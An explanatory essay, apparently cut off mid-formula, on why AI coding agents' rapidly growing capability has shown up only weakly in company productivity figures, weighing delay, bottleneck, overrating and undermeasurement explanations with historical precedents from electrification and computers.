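# The lag between AI coding tools' capability and their measured effect on company productivity

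## From a capable coding tool to a company's figures

AI coding tools use large language models, AI systems trained on vast amounts of text and code, to write and change software. The first widely used one, in 2022, finished lines that a programmer had begun to type. The tools of 2026 can take a written assignment and return working code. Their effect on what companies produce has been much harder to detect. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and review code. They estimated that adopting every generation of tool multiplied the lines of code a developer produced by about 17 but raised the number of software releases by only 30%. A release doesn't necessarily earn a company anything, and studies of whole companies generally find smaller gains than studies of individual programmers.

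Economists disagree about why. Much of the disagreement turns on which stage of the work a given number describes, so the stages come first.

### One change, from complaint to release

Suppose an online shop's app rejects any postcode typed with a space. A customer complains, and someone at the company opens an issue, which is a written entry in the team's shared list of faults and requested features. The team agrees on what the app should do instead, and a programmer takes on the issue.

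The programmer works on a branch, a separate copy of the code where mistakes don't affect anyone else. The programmer saves the correction as a commit, a set of related changes with a short description, which the team can later undo. A postcode fix may take one commit, while a new payment system may take hundreds. When the work is ready, the programmer opens a pull request, which submits the commits for code review. Another programmer then reads the changes, may ask for corrections, and merges them into the main code. Customers get the fix only when the company packages the main code as a release, a numbered version with a list of changes.

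Each stage combines the output of the one before, so counts taken at different stages can change by very different amounts. If an agent repairs a shop's postcode field with 300 lines of code where a person would have written 30, the line count is ten times as high, but the number of repairs is the same.

### Three generations of tool

GitHub launched Copilot, the first widely adopted autocomplete tool, in June 2022. It reads the code around the cursor and suggests code that might come next, which the programmer accepts or rejects. For the postcode fault, the programmer would still have to find the right file and understand the problem, but could type less of the fix. Many programmers also began pasting code into and out of chatbots after OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Demirer and colleagues leave chatbots out of their study because people also use them for many things besides coding.

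Interactive agents arrived in early 2025, including Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview. The programmer describes a problem in ordinary language, and the agent searches the code, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again if they fail, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. Better models helped make these agents possible, as did software that lets a model work with code. Bhati (2026) recounts in *Agentic AI in the Software Development Lifecycle* that Princeton researchers had built commands that let a model navigate, edit and test code. With those commands, the same model solved 12.5% of real GitHub issues, a much larger share than before.

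Autonomous agents followed within months. On May 19, 2025, GitHub introduced one that programmers can assign an issue to, as they would to a colleague. It starts up on a remote computer, finds and edits the relevant code, runs tests and prepares a draft pull request before notifying the programmer, who might not see the postcode repair until it is complete. The distinction between interactive and autonomous agents has since become less clear. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex can work either way, depending on how large a task the programmer hands over and how closely they supervise it.

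A coding tool's effect on a company depends on how far along the software production process it reaches. Autocomplete only speeds up writing lines of code. Interactive agents write whole files and give some help with commits and pull requests, while autonomous agents produce commits and pull requests themselves. In Demirer and colleagues' scheme, none of these tools is involved in the release.

### How fast capability has grown

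The best-known measure of capability comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), an organisation that tests what AI models can do. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that the model completes half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out the procedure. METR pays experienced professionals to complete software tasks and records how long they take. It then runs an AI agent on each task six times and fits a curve to the results. In its simplest form the curve is

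P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the time a human needs, β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and h is the time horizon. When t equals h, the formula gives exactly one half.

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) put the time horizon of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then among the strongest models, at around 50 minutes. By November 2026 the best public models reached up to 27 hours, according to *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). That is a rise of roughly thirtyfold in twenty months. The multiple is approximate partly because the test changed. METR had warned in May 2026 that its existing tasks could not reliably measure anything above 16 hours, and the 27-hour figure rests on newer, harder tasks.

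The trend has held up well under checking. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reworked the analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. Individual horizons were less stable. Counting failed human attempts, for instance, raised them by 28–47%. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that moving from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than moving from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

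Even a perfectly measured time horizon would not show how much a tool raises a company's productivity. METR's tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and results that a computer can score, and the people it times start without background knowledge of them. A two-hour task is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new contractor than by someone who has known the code for years. METR has also found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that they do worse when people judge the whole result than when an automatic check scores it.

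The larger problem is that programmers still spend time on the work they give to the tool. In a note on the limits of its own time-horizon measure, METR (2026) noted that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation, because the remaining failures tend to be more complicated and take more labour to fix. To estimate a speed-up from a time horizon, researchers would need to know how long programmers spend writing instructions, waiting, checking and repairing.

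The time a programmer spends instructing a model and checking its work can determine whether the model saves time overall. In a hypothetical case, a task takes four hours by hand and the model has a four-hour time horizon, so it succeeds half the time. If instructing and checking take one hour in total, the programmer spends one hour if the model succeeds and five if it fails, because the programmer must then do the task by hand. The average is three hours, a saving of a quarter. If instructing the same model and checking its work take two and a half hours, the average rises to four and a half hours, which is longer than doing the task by hand.

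Programmers can improve those odds by learning which tasks to delegate. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, an agent running GPT-5, with a horizon of about two and a quarter hours, succeeded every time on roughly a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A programmer who can tell these groups apart in advance will get much more from the agent than a 50% success rate suggests.

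### What productivity means

Labour productivity is output divided by the hours worked to produce it. Economists usually measure a company's output as value added, which is sales minus the cost of the goods and services it buys from others, adjusted for price changes. Company accounts rarely include hours worked, so many studies use revenue or value added per employee instead.

By that definition, a programmer can become much faster while the company's productivity stays the same. If the postcode repair takes one hour instead of four, the shop gains only if it sells more as a result, uses the three spare hours for something valuable, or pays for fewer hours. Subscriptions to AI tools count as purchases from others, so they reduce value added from the day the company starts paying.

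The effect on a company's productivity also depends on programmers' share of its working hours. Suppose that share is 5% and a tool halves the time that all their work takes. If the company cuts the hours saved and its output stays the same, total hours fall by 2.5% and labour productivity rises by about 2.6%. That is far smaller than the doubling of programmers' speed, though it would be a good year's growth for most companies.

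### Three delays

Measured gains can also arrive later than a capable tool does, because of three different delays that are often treated as one. One is the adoption delay, the time between a tool becoming available and a company starting to use it. Security reviews, contracts and budgets all lengthen it.

A payoff delay follows, between using the tool and getting better results from it. Staff have to learn which tasks to hand over, and managers may have to change how teams plan and review work. There is some sign of such learning in Anthropic's usage data. Bhati notes that experienced users of its Claude models are substantially more successful than newcomers.

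The reporting delay is the time between a result and its appearance in published data. Demirer and colleagues point out that most existing estimates of AI's effect on productivity concern early tools, mainly autocomplete and chatbots. A study dated 2026 may therefore describe software that programmers no longer use. Coding tools change so quickly that a study using two-year-old data can miss interactive and autonomous agents altogether.

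Each delay produces a different pattern. A long adoption delay appears as low use, and a long payoff delay as heavy use with flat results. With a reporting delay, companies already have the gains, and researchers will find them when newer data arrive.

### How researchers measure an effect

A randomised trial assigns tools to participants by lottery. With enough participants, the groups are alike on average in skill, motivation and everything else, so any later difference between them must come from the tool or from chance. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a small pilot, randomly assigned participants to one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Everyone had eight hours of active working time to make the same program run faster. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to reach the standard that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a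 speed-up of 1.8 times. Setting a single task stopped participants from choosing work that suited the AI, but it also means the result applies only to that task. The trial compared two AI models, so it doesn't estimate the gain over working without AI.

Results can shrink outside the laboratory. Among the studies of Copilot that Bhati collects, one controlled experiment found that programmers finished a set exercise 55.8% faster, while field experiments found about 13–22% more pull requests a week at Microsoft and 8–9% more at the consulting firm Accenture. Because these studies measured different things, the comparison only suggests a drop. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) adds that many developers now run several agents at once, and "time per task" means little when they work on several tasks at the same time.

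It is hard to randomly assign a tool to whole companies for years, so researchers often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change among adopters with the change among non-adopters over the same period. If adopters go from 10 commits a week to 16 while similar non-adopters go from 10 to 12, the estimated effect is 6 minus 2, or 4 commits a week. The estimate is right only if the two groups would have changed by the same amount without the tool, which economists call the parallel trends assumption. This assumption fails if, for example, programmers adopt an agent just as a busy project begins.

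Demirer and colleagues used a similar design. They worried that many apparent non-adopters were using AI privately, so they matched each adopter with a similarly active developer from the same calendar week one year earlier. They then checked that the two groups had followed similar trends before adoption, and repeated the analysis with non-AI coding tools to see whether adopting any new tool would produce the same jump. These checks make a selection effect less likely, but they cannot rule one out the way random assignment would.

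Both methods produce an estimate with a margin of error, usually a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the study many times, 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The interval can be very wide. METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. For studies of companies, the width matters as much as the central figure. An estimated gain of 2%, with an interval from a loss of 3% to a gain of 7%, is compatible with both no effect and a large one. The interval covers only chance variation. A bigger sample will narrow it but won't correct the error that comes from choosing unrepresentative tasks or companies.

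### Four explanations

Economists and software researchers have offered four main explanations for the gap between the tools' capability and companies' productivity figures. The explanations can all be partly true, and the dispute is over how much of the gap each one explains.

- **Delay:** companies need time to adopt the tools and to reorganise work around them, so most of the gain is still to come.
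- **Bottlenecks:** writing code is only one stage of producing software, and slower stages such as review and release hold back the rest.
- **Overrating:** the tools help less in everyday work than their users believe and than the most favourable tests suggest.
- **Undermeasurement:** companies are already gaining, but their accounts and the official statistics fail to record much of it.

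## The case for delay: electricity, computers and the cost of reorganising

The case for delay rests mainly on two earlier general-purpose technologies, electricity and computers. Such technologies spread across most of the economy and prompt further inventions. American factories began using electric motors in the 1880s, but their productivity didn't surge until the 1920s. Companies had been buying computers for decades before US productivity growth picked up in the late 1990s.

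### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The economic historian Paul David made the comparison between electricity and computers famous in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). He argued that an observer in 1900 could have seen dynamos (machines that turn motion into electricity) everywhere but found no sign of their effect in the productivity figures. Economists in the 1980s were saying the same about computers.

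*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983), a history that David drew on, describes how factories worked before electricity. One large steam engine turned iron or steel shafts that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. Every shaft turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop a whole room or the entire factory. The machines stood in rows parallel to the shafts, regardless of the order of the work.

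Factory owners first used electricity to drive machinery in about 1883, a year after Thomas Edison began selling it. The earliest adopters replaced the steam engine with a motor but kept the shafts and belts. One motor drove 1,200 looms this way at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut.

In the 1890s some owners gave each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Managers could then put related machines in one department and stop one group while the others ran. Coal consumption typically fell by 20–25%, but fuel was only about 0.5–3% of the cost of production, so the direct saving was less than 1% of costs.

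The larger gains came from fitting every machine with its own motor and removing the shafts. Engineers at first advised against this for all but the biggest machines. Each motor had to handle its machine's heaviest load, so a factory needed five to seven times as much motor capacity as when machines shared motors. In return, managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and move materials over shorter distances. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor, and electricians could rewire one section without shutting down the rest. S. M. Vauclain, the superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works, would have installed electric drive even if it had used several times as much power as shafts and belts.

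The table below combines figures from Devine and from David and Wright (2003), in *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges*.

| Year | Electric motors' share of US factory power | Manufacturing output per hour (1879 = 100) |
|---|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% | 146 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 |
| 1919 | just over 50% | 187 |
| 1929 | about 78% | 322 |

Output per hour rose by 14% in the decade to 1909 and by 12% in the decade to 1919, even as electricity came to supply half of all factory power. It then rose by 72% in the 1920s. Total factor productivity, which compares output with all recorded inputs instead of hours alone, also grew faster in manufacturing, going from less than 1% a year for about three decades to more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. Growth sped up in thirteen of the fourteen major industry groups, so the cause was probably something they had in common.

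David and Wright attribute the long wait largely to the old factories, which still worked. An owner with a building full of shafts had little reason to tear it down and could add a few motors instead. Electricity from the new regional power companies also became much cheaper after about 1914. When investment boomed in the 1920s, companies built factories designed for individual motors, often on a single storey.

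Electricity explains only part of the surge. In his 1990 paper, David found that growth in electric motor capacity could account statistically for about half of the acceleration in manufacturing productivity. His later work with Wright gives equal weight to changes in the labour market. Mass immigration from Europe ended, and by the early 1920s industrial wages were 50–70% higher, relative to other prices, than a decade earlier. Employers became choosier about hiring, and workers stayed longer in their jobs.

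Electrification also produced a gap between individual results and wider statistics, similar to the present one. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, summarised manufacturers' reports on electric drive. Many reported raising output by 20 or 30%, or more, with the same floor space, machinery and number of workers. Measured national productivity did not surge until nearly two decades later. These manufacturers had chosen both to electrify and to report their results, so the typical factory probably gained less. Still, their reports suggest that large gains in some workplaces can coexist with slow overall productivity growth for a long time.

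### Computers in the office

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Productivity growth stayed slow for years afterwards. *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth* (David, 2000) reports that US output per hour grew by only 0.83% a year between 1988 and 1996. It had grown by about 3% a year from 1950 to 1972.

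Economists at the time offered three explanations, all of which have returned in the debate about AI. Some thought the statistics missed the gains, some thought enthusiasts had oversold computers, and others thought companies needed much longer to adapt. David favoured the third explanation but saw the three as compatible. A new technology brings new products and a great deal of learning, which are both hard to measure, so the statistics get worse in the same years that real gains are slow to come. Early enthusiasm also leads people to underestimate the obstacles, and they may then dismiss the technology when it disappoints them.

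The personal computer shows how a better tool can leave an organisation's output almost unchanged. In the 1980s, general-purpose machines displaced computers built for particular jobs, such as word processing. Office workers could make more documents, and better-looking ones, but in David's account this did little to change how groups worked together. Owning a personal computer could cost a business ten times its purchase price, including training, support and maintenance, and even a business letter now involved house templates, file storage and backups.

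US productivity growth eventually recovered, with output per hour rising by nearly 3% a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades. The timing fits the delay argument, but national figures cannot establish the cause. Part of the acceleration came from the computer industry, which was making far more powerful machines at lower prices. Another part came from capital deepening, an increase in equipment per worker.

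In *Computing Productivity* (2003), Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data on 527 large US companies from 1987 to 1994 to test whether those that added more computers also increased their output more, after allowing for the labour and other capital they used. Over one-year intervals, computers added about as much to output as expected from their cost. Over intervals of five to seven years, the contribution was up to five times as large. Brynjolfsson and Hitt concluded that companies had made other changes alongside the computers, and that these changes took years to raise output.

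Measurement error could also explain some of the fivefold difference. Errors in a company's recorded computer stock tend to hide more of the true relationship over one year than over seven, because the real changes in one year are smaller. Other studies that David reviews independently support the role of reorganisation. They found that the unusually high returns on computers mostly disappeared once researchers accounted for workers' skills, training programmes and company restructuring. The computers had seemed so profitable because companies that bought them were also spending money on people and procedures.

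The finding matters for studies of coding tools because a researcher who had followed those 527 companies for only one year would have concluded that computers were an ordinary investment.

### How long technologies take to spread

In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (2010), Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn estimated when 166 countries adopted 15 technologies, including electricity and computers, over two centuries. On average, a country adopted a technology 45 years after its invention. The lag varied greatly between technologies and countries, and it was shorter for newer technologies.

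That average is a poor forecast for coding tools. Comin and Hobijn measured the time from invention to a country's first adoption, but programmers in many countries could subscribe to Copilot as soon as GitHub launched it. Most of the adoption delay that held back steamships and railways has gone. Each company still faces a delay between adopting the tools and seeing the payoff, and the five to seven years in Brynjolfsson and Hitt's data are a better guide to that delay than the 45-year average.

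### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson set out a theory of the payoff delay in *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021). They start from the fact that when a company buys a new technology, its staff must also learn new skills, write new procedures and reorganise their work. Economists call spending on this work intangible investment, because it creates a lasting asset with no physical form. Accounts record the wages of the people who do the work but mostly leave out the asset.

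The omission distorts measured productivity. During the reorganisation, employees appear to be working without producing anything, so productivity looks worse than it is. Once the new procedures start to raise output, no recorded investment explains the increase, so productivity growth looks better than it is. A graph of the measured figures dips and then climbs, a little like the letter J.

Suppose ten engineers produce output worth 100 a year. Their company buys a coding tool and moves two of them to retraining colleagues and rebuilding the code review process. The other eight would normally produce 80, but the tool makes them 10% more productive, so they produce 88. The next year, with the reorganisation complete, all ten return to their usual work and produce 130.

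| | Before | During reorganisation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded output | 100 | 88 | 130 |
| Unrecorded investment | 0 | 20 | 0 |
| True output | 100 | 108 | 130 |
| Recorded output per engineer | 10 | 8.8 | 13 |

The company's measured productivity fell 12% in the year it adopted the tool. If the two engineers' work was worth the 20 they would otherwise have produced, true output rose 8%. The following year, measured productivity rose 48%, compared with a true rise of about 20%.

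The same reasoning gives an approximate rule for a whole economy:

measured growth − true growth ≈ (s_K × g_K) − (s_I × g_I)

Growth here means growth in total factor productivity. In the formula, g_I is the growth of unrecorded investment and s_I is its size relative to output, while g_K is the growth of the stock of skills and procedures that the investment has built and s_K is the share of output earned by that stock. Early in a transition, investment grows quickly while the stock is still small. For example, if unrecorded investment equals 2% of output and grows by 50% in a year, while the stock earns 3% of output and grows by 5%, measured growth is 0.85 percentage points too low. Later, investment levels off while the stock is large and still growing, so measured growth is too high.

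Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimated that counting the intangible investment linked to computer hardware and software would put US total factor productivity 15.9% above the official level, as aleximas reports in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the research. That gap built up over many years, so the official growth figure for any one year was off by much less.

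The theory relies on a value that is hard to observe. In the example, the two engineers' work is worth 20 only if the new review process succeeds. If the company abandons it after a year, they produced nothing of lasting value, and the recorded 88 was accurate. David made a similar point about computers, arguing that companies in a transition spend heavily on methods that turn out to be dead ends.

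The example also shows why a company might put off reorganising. If all ten engineers had carried on as usual, the tool's 10% gain would have brought output to 110. Compared with that, reorganising lowers output by 22 in the first year and raises it by 20 in each later year, so the company has a net gain only in the third year. Coding tools have been changing faster than that. A company that rebuilt its procedures around interactive agents in early 2025 had autonomous agents to consider within months. Managers who expect another change may reasonably wait, which would lengthen the delay.

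### A test on industrial AI

The most direct test of a J-curve for AI comes from American manufacturing. In *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) used a 2021 Census Bureau survey of about 28,500 plants, which asked about machine vision, AI-guided robots, and the use of AI in jobs such as quality control and maintenance. About 23% of US plants used any AI. The researchers combined the answers into an index of AI use and measured effects per standard deviation, which is a measure of how much plants typically differ from the average.

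In the first comparison, plants one standard deviation higher in AI use had total factor productivity about 1.3% lower than plants similar in size, industry, equipment, management and use of other digital tools. This comparison can mislead if plants that use more AI also differ in ways the survey did not record.

The researchers therefore also used an instrumental variable, something that changes AI use but should have no other effect on productivity. Their variable was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants without that obstacle scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on AI use, and their output per worker was about 6% lower. If AI use alone caused that shortfall, the effect of a full standard deviation would be about twelve times as large on a logarithmic scale, which is a 54% fall in output per worker. The equivalent fall in total factor productivity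 is about 44%. The paper reports the fall in total factor productivity as around 60 percentage points because it treats the logarithmic figure as a percentage. Average profits per plant fell by about $11 million, roughly as much as the average plant earned.

The direction of those estimates is more certain than their size. Multiplying by twelve also magnifies any other difference between plants with and without AI expertise. McElheran and colleagues checked for this in workshops that make small custom orders and in companies with a single plant, where expertise had no detectable effect on AI use. Productivity in these groups did not differ by expertise, which is what we would expect if expertise affects productivity only through AI. Even so, the 95% interval runs from a fall of about 13% to a fall of about 65%. The result also applies only to the roughly 3% of plants whose AI use depended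 on having the expertise, and these were less digitised than most.

A separate analysis followed about 55,000 manufacturing companies from 2012, when almost none used AI, to 2017. Comparing each company with its own past removed any fixed differences between adopters and others. An increase of one standard deviation in AI use was associated with a fall of about 2% in productivity and 2.6% in sales. A dip appears in all three analyses, but its size ranges from 1% to 44%. Five years had given some companies time to recover, and errors in measuring AI use also shrink this kind of estimate, but neither seems enough to explain such different figures.

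The rising part of the J is much weaker. Companies that already used AI in 2017 grew faster over the next four years. Per standard deviation, growth was about 0.3 percentage points higher for labour productivity, 0.5 points for revenue and 0.8 points for employment. On those figures, adopters had recovered only a fraction of even the 2% loss by 2021. The sample leaves out companies that closed, and McElheran and colleagues acknowledge that this and other selection effects probably exaggerate the later gains.

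AI use increased the plants' stock of half-finished goods, a sign that the stages of production were no longer well coordinated. Plants also bought more robots and cut staff. Plants at least 25 years old suffered nearly all of the productivity loss, and they also dropped some established management practices. Fewer of their ordinary workers reviewed performance figures or knew the production targets. The researchers calculate that this decline in management practices explains about a third of the older plants' loss.

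Between 2012 and 2017, the estimated effect of AI on productivity was positive for companies less than about 13 years old and negative for older ones. Plants also gained when other plants in the same company used AI, presumably because they could learn from one another.

These results support the idea of an early loss, but of a different kind from the one in the ten-engineer example, where the eight remaining engineers became more productive and the loss appeared only in the accounts. McElheran and colleagues attribute the dip mainly to real disruption, and much less to unrecorded investment. If the eight engineers in the example instead became 5% less productive because the new process confused them, they would produce 76. Adding the 20 of unrecorded investment would bring true output to 96, still below where it started. aleximas cites the manufacturing study as a sign that investment in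 AI may be masking productivity gains, but the study's evidence points more towards gains that did not yet exist.

The study is also an imperfect guide to software. Its data end in 2021, the year before Copilot's launch. A factory that disrupts its production line also loses output at once, whereas a software team can try an agent on one project and carry on as before with the rest.

### Whether companies are reorganising now

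Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), prominent supporters of the delay argument, call advanced AI a transformative general-purpose technology in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They expect the pace of its effects to depend more on how fast people and organisations change than on how fast the technology improves. They contrast this view with the belief that a sufficiently intelligent AI would overcome the obstacles to such change. Their essay announces a new research organisation and does not test the view. If they are right, the thirtyfold rise in time horizons since March 2025 is a poor guide to how soon companies' productivity will rise.

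Reports from executives suggest that many companies have barely begun to change. Peck (2026) reported in November, in *AI's anti-change agents*, that executives thought most companies had paid for AI tools without working out what to do next. In *The Organizational AI Gap*, Mollick (2026) reported that executives at companies that had adopted AI aggressively described teams of two or three people who had become ten to a hundred times more productive than a year earlier. The executives said these teams finished projects that would have occupied dozens of people for months, but also got in the way of the legal, marketing and sales departments and set off political fights over who should do what.

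Nobody measured those multiples, and executives have reason to remember the teams with the most striking results. But Mollick's explanation closely resembles David's account of the personal computer. Current AI systems let one person work with one AI or direct many agents. A company that gives them to 10,000 people has 10,000 private accounts but doesn't yet have a better way for those people to work together.

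Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues surveyed 734 senior financial executives at US companies for *AI, productivity, and work*. The companies spent little on AI per employee, and more than half of that spending went on subscriptions, services and training. Capital deepening, which was central to the productivity revival of the 1990s, accounts for only about 15% of the near-term productivity growth they attribute to AI.

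Low spending on AI makes it less likely that a large unrecorded investment is masking the gains. If companies were in the middle of the J-curve, many of their staff would be retraining colleagues and redesigning procedures. The survey could miss some of this work, because a company may not count its own employees' time as spending on AI. But if most companies have not started to reorganise, little investment is going unrecorded, and the years of disruption are still to come.

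### How well the precedents apply

Electricity was a known success when David used it as a precedent, and every technology in Comin and Hobijn's data also spread widely. A researcher who collects only successes will always find that early disappointment gave way to large gains. Computers were a fairer test, because the statistics still showed almost no gains when David argued that they might come. David also recalled that the atomic age opened with promises of power too cheap to meter. Nuclear stations never generated electricity that cheaply, but in 1960 someone could have defended those promises by pointing to the slow start of the electric motor.

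Supporters of the delay argument can accept this and still keep part of their case. The precedents show that small gains in the first few years are weak evidence against large gains later, though they don't show that large gains will follow. David claimed little more. He warned that nothing guaranteed a positive effect and that gains depended on whether companies and governments made the necessary changes. Supporters need evidence about coding tools themselves to show that they belong with the technologies that succeeded.

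Another objection to the comparison is that much of electricity's delay came from existing factories that were too good to demolish, whereas companies can install a coding agent without replacing buildings. Electric motors were also poor at first. Most of those made before 1885 had less than one horsepower, and cheap power from large stations came decades later. Some of the forty-year delay was therefore spent waiting for the technology to improve, while coding tools have improved dramatically in four years.

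Computers are a better precedent than electricity for AI coding tools, because neither computers nor the tools required new buildings. Even so, the returns from computers took five to seven years to appear in the companies Brynjolfsson and Hitt studied. In manufacturing, too, a good part of the loss from AI came through management practices. Reorganising people therefore seems able to delay returns by several years on its own, though nothing in the evidence suggests software companies would need forty years.

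The most serious problem with a theory of delay is that it can explain almost any result. Small effects fit it today and would still fit it next year. A fall in productivity would fit even better, because the J-curve predicts one. Unless the theory's supporters say what evidence would count against it, poor results cannot show whether the gains are late or will never come.

The theory also predicts which companies should gain and when, which makes it easier to test. A company's gains should be larger the longer ago it adopted the tools, as they were with computers. Among companies with the same tools, those that have changed how they plan, review and release software should do better than those that have only bought subscriptions. Younger companies should suffer less disruption. If hidden investment explains the low figures, researchers should be able to find it in the hours staff spend on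 training and redesign.

Counted from Copilot's launch in June 2022, Brynjolfsson and Hitt's intervals of five to seven years suggest larger gains roughly between 2027 and 2029, so the small effects recorded so far are unsurprising even for autocomplete. Counted from the first interactive agents in early 2025, they suggest 2030 to 2032. Supporters of the delay explanation could restart the count with every new generation of tool, and sometimes they would be right to, since an autonomous agent calls for different procedures from autocomplete. But if most companies that reorganised around agents in 2025 had gained nothing by 2032, delay would no longer be a credible explanation, because they would have waited as long as the longest interval in that study.

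## The case for bottlenecks: faster coding leaves other stages unchanged

According to the bottleneck explanation, today's measurements of small effects are roughly accurate, and the effects will stay small as long as the tools speed up only part of the work. A company whose programmers write code three times as fast must still decide what to build, review the code, release it and sell it. If those stages take as long as before, the gain won't grow over the next few years, as supporters of the delay explanation expect it to.

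### Amdahl's law

The simplest version of the argument comes from computer engineering. In 1967 Gene Amdahl, a designer of mainframe computers, pointed out that adding processors speeds up only the part of a program that several processors can share. The rest takes as long as ever and soon makes up most of the running time. Engineers write this as

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/k)

where p is the share of the original time that the improvement affects, and k is how many times faster that part becomes.

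Suppose a programmer spends 30% of a 40-hour week writing code and the rest planning, testing, reviewing colleagues' work and sitting in meetings. A tool that doubles coding speed cuts the week's work to 34 hours, an overall speed-up of 1.18 times. If coding becomes ten times as fast, the overall speed-up is 1.37 times. Even if coding becomes instant, the other 28 hours remain, so the overall speed-up is only 1.43 times.

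The overall speed-up depends heavily on p, the share of working time that the tool speeds up. Someone who spends 60% of their time coding would work 2.5 times as fast overall if coding were instant. A tool can also raise p by taking on more kinds of work, as agents do when they run tests or draft pull requests.

### From the O-ring to weak links

Amdahl's law deals only with time. In a related theory, the economist Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993, bad work at one stage also ruins good work at the others. The space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986 because rubber seals called O-rings failed. The accident partly inspired the model, according to Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026). Kremer multiplied together the quality of every task that goes into a product. If a product needs ten tasks and each goes right 90% of the time, all ten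 go right only about 35% of the time. Perfecting five of them raises that to 59%, the most that improving those five can achieve.

*The Dynamic Theory of Economic Complexity* (2025) traces this idea to a 1957 paper on research productivity by William Shockley. Economists have since used the idea to explain why some countries are so much richer than others, and more recently to study AI.

Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, calls such tasks weak links. In Kremer's model, the limit exists because no task can be done better than perfectly, whereas in Jones's, a company can have an unlimited amount of one input and still lack the others. How much a shortage limits output depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which measures how easily one input replaces another. At zero, inputs are useful only in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Below 1, a shortage of one input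 limits output no matter how plentiful the other is. At 1 or above, enough of one input can make up for any shortage of the other.

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, work out what happens if machines become infinitely productive at some tasks and nothing else changes. If those tasks account for a share s of the economy's costs, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

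Software is about 2% of US GDP. If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 0.5, an unlimited supply of software would raise GDP by about 2%. At 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, the gain is about 0.9%. They estimate that cognitive work that can be done remotely at a computer makes up a third of GDP. If AI took over all of that work and made it infinitely productive, GDP would rise by about 19%, again with σ at 0.3.

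The same arithmetic gives a rough estimate for a company. If software work makes up 10% of a retailer's costs and σ is 0.3, an unlimited supply of that work would raise the retailer's output by less than 5%. A 2% gain from a good but limited tool would then be about what the theory predicts. That share is much higher at a software company, so its gain should be larger.

This argument depends on σ being below 1, and the history of computers suggests that it is. Chips now hold about 50 million times as many transistors as they did in the 1970s. If computing power could easily replace other inputs, businesses would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it became cheaper. Jones and Tonetti find that computers' share of the income US businesses generate rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% during the late 1990s, then fell to 3.0%. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives a more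 concrete reason, which is that computers do difficult calculations very quickly, but people still have to decide which calculations to do. These figures cover the whole economy, though, and σ inside a software team could be quite different.

Jones and Tonetti also offer some historical support for the claim that waiting isn't enough. They estimate that if US businesses had automated no new tasks after 1950, while machines kept improving at the tasks they already did, at least 87% of the growth in total factor productivity between 1950 and 2023 would have disappeared. On this account, most growth came from giving machines new tasks rather than from making them better at old ones. The measurement is shaky, because Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks businesses had automated and when. If the true rate of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, their minimum estimate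 of how much faster machines improved than people drops from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1.

### How a gain shrinks from stage to stage

Demirer and colleagues apply the weak-link idea to the successive stages of making one piece of software. Their model has six: lines of code, files, commits, pull requests, projects and releases. At every stage after the first, the work arriving from the stage below combines with effort at that stage, such as reviewing, coordinating and making design decisions. If a tool multiplies the arriving work by A and the effort stays the same, the stage's output rises by a factor of

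[θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

- **A** is the increase in arriving work, so A = 2 means twice as much.
- **θ** (theta), between 0 and 1, is how strongly the stage's output responds to arriving work at the start. If θ is 0.5, 1% more work raises output by about 0.5%.
- **σ** is the elasticity of substitution between arriving work and effort at that stage.
- **ρ** (rho) is σ rewritten in the form the formula needs. It is negative whenever σ is below 1.

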